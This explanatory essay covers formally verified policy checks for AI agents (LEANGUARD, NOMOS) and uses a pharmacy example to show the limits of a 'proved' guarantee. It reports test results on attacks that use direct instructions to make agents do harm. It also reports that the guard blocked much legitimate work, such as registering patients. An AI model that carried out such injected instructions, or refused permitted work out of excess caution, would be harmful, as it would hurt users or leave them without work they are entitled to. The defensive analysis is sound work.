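Each element depends on the one before it. If an element scores below 0.65, the pipeline sets the score of any element that depends on it to 0. With a score of 0.65 for the memory chips, the total would be 77.6 percent, but with 0.64 it would be 27.6 percent. Lean would certify either calculation, but nobody can estimate how well a product matches a sentence to within 0.01.

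Some premises are legal judgements that a user has to supply. For example, a patent owner who narrowed a claim while applying for the patent usually can't later reclaim what was given up, but there is an exception for products that were unforeseeable at the time. Lawyers might argue for months about whether a product was unforeseeable, but the answer is entered into the calculation as "true" or "false".

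Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures someone types in. That guarantee is complete only for the central calculation, since parts of the other analyses have only informal proofs. The system's one case study is an invented claim, so there is no court decision to compare it with. A proved score of 84 percent helps show how a conclusion depends on each judgement, but it isn't an 84 percent probability of infringement.

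### Rules that make facts and rules that describe them

The value of a guarantee depends largely on the kind of rules it uses. Some rules create the facts they state. An employee is eligible for parental leave because her employer decided that people like her would be, and no experiment could show that the employer was wrong about who is eligible. Access permissions and a shop's refund policy work the same way. Other rules describe facts that hold anyway. For example, ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for a patient on warfarin, whatever a pharmacy decides.

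The two kinds of rule differ in what happens when their author changes them. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, its future customers have only 14 days, unless a law gives them longer. But a pharmacist who deletes aspirin from the list of drugs that interact with warfarin doesn't change how often patients who take both will bleed.

A rule that makes facts can't be false as long as its author had the authority to make it. But its formal version can be out of date or misstate what the author meant, for example by requiring more than 12 months of service where the handbook requires at least 12. People can settle both doubts by asking the author or reading the current document. A rule that describes facts raises the same doubts but can also be false, and nobody has the authority to settle whether it is true.

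LEANGUARD and NOMOS were therefore tested on the easier kind of rule, which is true because an institution sets it. An airline decides whether a passenger may change a booking, so a good result there doesn't show that the same method would work for drug interactions. AWS recommends its checks for both human resources and healthcare. A hospital document could contain both visiting hours and advice on drug doses. A check against either could return VALID, but while the hospital decides its visiting hours, its advice on doses could still be wrong.

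Many guarantees use both kinds of rule. The employer's decision makes a full-time employee eligible after 12 months, but whether she has worked there for 18 months is a question of fact, and the payroll records may be wrong. A company can also settle who has permission to read a file by deciding that only managers may read it, but whether this keeps the file secret depends on what the managers do with it.

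If "may dispense" means "our policy permits the sale", the pharmacy's own rule makes it true, but if it means "the sale is safe", the rule only describes a fact and could be wrong. Much of the danger comes from proving that the policy permits a sale and then advertising that the sale is safe.

### Wording a guarantee

The pharmacy might be tempted to put up this sign:

> We mathematically prove that every medicine we dispense is safe for you.

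The kernel has never checked a proof that any medicine is safe, only proofs that the rules allow a sale. The sign also leaves out the premises and has no date, so customers can't tell what the program looked at or whether anyone has updated the list this year. A better version would be:

> Before each sale, a program checks your prescription, and the allergies and medicines in your record, against our dispensing rules (version 12, 1 October 2026). It uses a list of drug interactions that our pharmacist last reviewed on 15 September 2026. It cannot account for medicines or illnesses missing from your record, or for interactions missing from the list. Please tell us if you have ever had a stomach ulcer or take anything we did not supply.

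This statement is longer and less impressive, but it is true. It also prompts customers to supply two of the facts that the program is most likely to lack. Auditors need a fuller statement that gives the kernel's name and version, lists the premises about the record and the cabinet, and describes the evidence for each premise.

Better wording doesn't protect the patient on warfarin. She can read that the list may have gaps, but she can't know that ibuprofen is missing from it. The pharmacy also has to change how it runs the program.

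### Unknowns, owners and dates

The program should be able to return "unknown" and send the sale to a pharmacist, for example when a patient takes a herbal remedy the model doesn't include, when nobody has updated the record for a year, or when nobody has declared a drug's interaction list complete. In one set of experiments, LEANGUARD stopped 5,792 actions because it couldn't determine what they would do.

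But a program can return "unknown" only for gaps it can detect, and the missing term for stomach ulcers isn't one of them. For the most dangerous drugs, a pharmacist should therefore review every sale, including those the program approves. If one sale in 200 involves warfarin, a pharmacy with 300 sales a day would have only one or two of these to review, which is little work for catching a mistake that the proof can't.

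Each rule also needs an owner, a named person who has to answer for it and decide when to check it again:

| Premise | Kind | Owner | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sale needs a valid prescription | Makes facts | Manager | The law or the pharmacy's policy changes |
| The interaction list for warfarin is complete | Describes facts | Senior pharmacist | A new drug, a new edition of the reference work or a report of harm |
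| The record lists every drug the patient takes | Describes facts | Pharmacist on duty | Every visit |
| Each command releases at most one package | Describes facts | Maintenance engineer | A repair or an alarm from the scale |

The owner of a rule that makes facts mostly has to watch for decisions that change it, while the owner of a rule that describes facts has to watch for evidence against it. A rule without an owner tends to stay in the program after everyone has forgotten why it is there.

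After any change, the pharmacy should repeat the consistency check and the test cases, and apply the new rules to past sales, as NOMOS does with old conversations. It also has to make sure the new rules are the ones in use. AWS lets a company edit a draft of its policy while its chatbot continues to use a fixed, numbered version. This prevents unfinished edits from reaching customers, but the chatbot will also keep using an old rule that has been corrected in the draft until someone deploys the new version.

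Stored certificates are useful when a premise turns out to be false. Once the pharmacy has added ibuprofen to the list, it can search its certificates for every sale that relied on the premise that warfarin and ibuprofen are not paired, and phone those patients the same day. If the system had recorded only "approved", the staff would have to work out which sales were affected.

### Wrong refusals and misplaced trust

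A checker that refuses whenever there is any doubt can block a lot of legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on tasks in which someone tries to make an agent do harm. Attacks through direct instructions succeeded 57.9 percent of the time without it and 5.9 percent with it. But the agents had permission only to read data in these tests, so LEANGUARD also stopped legitimate changes, such as registering patients in the medical tasks, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

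How much the rules reduce an agent's success on ordinary tasks depends on the kind of work. One rule that NOMOS produced allows an agent to write only to people and channels the user has named. In a test with a workplace messaging system, no attack succeeded under the rules, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent, because the agent often had to find the right channel by reading earlier messages. For travel bookings, where users usually name the hotel they want, success on ordinary tasks fell only from 75 to 70 percent.

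In a pharmacy, a wrong refusal can leave a patient without an antibiotic over a weekend. Referring a sale to a pharmacist is usually better than refusing it, but it takes time. At five minutes each, 100 referrals take a little over eight hours, which is worthwhile if one of them prevents a serious bleed. If it takes 10,000 referrals to prevent one, the pharmacist spends more than 800 hours on them and could probably prevent more harm by doing something else.

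Explaining a refusal makes the problem easier to fix. When LEANGUARD identified the broken rule, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1 percent of the refused actions, compared with 5.5 percent when it gave no reason. For example, a pharmacist who reads "no record of kidney function" can ask the patient instead of guessing why the request was refused.

Wrong refusals are also easier to notice than wrong approvals, because customers complain immediately when they are wrongly refused. A wrong approval looks like any other sale unless it harms someone, and often it doesn't. The pharmacy will therefore face constant pressure to loosen its rules, and the complaints won't show which rules were preventing harm.

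Misplaced trust is harder to measure. A pharmacist who sees the word "proved" next to a sale may check it less carefully, and her review would then be of little use. The customer-service experiments with LEANGUARD and NOMOS can't show how often this happens, because language models played the customers. The pharmacy could find out by occasionally adding invented sales with a known mistake to the pharmacist's queue and marking half of them "proved". If she catches fewer mistakes in the marked sales, the label is making her review worse and the pharmacy should remove it.
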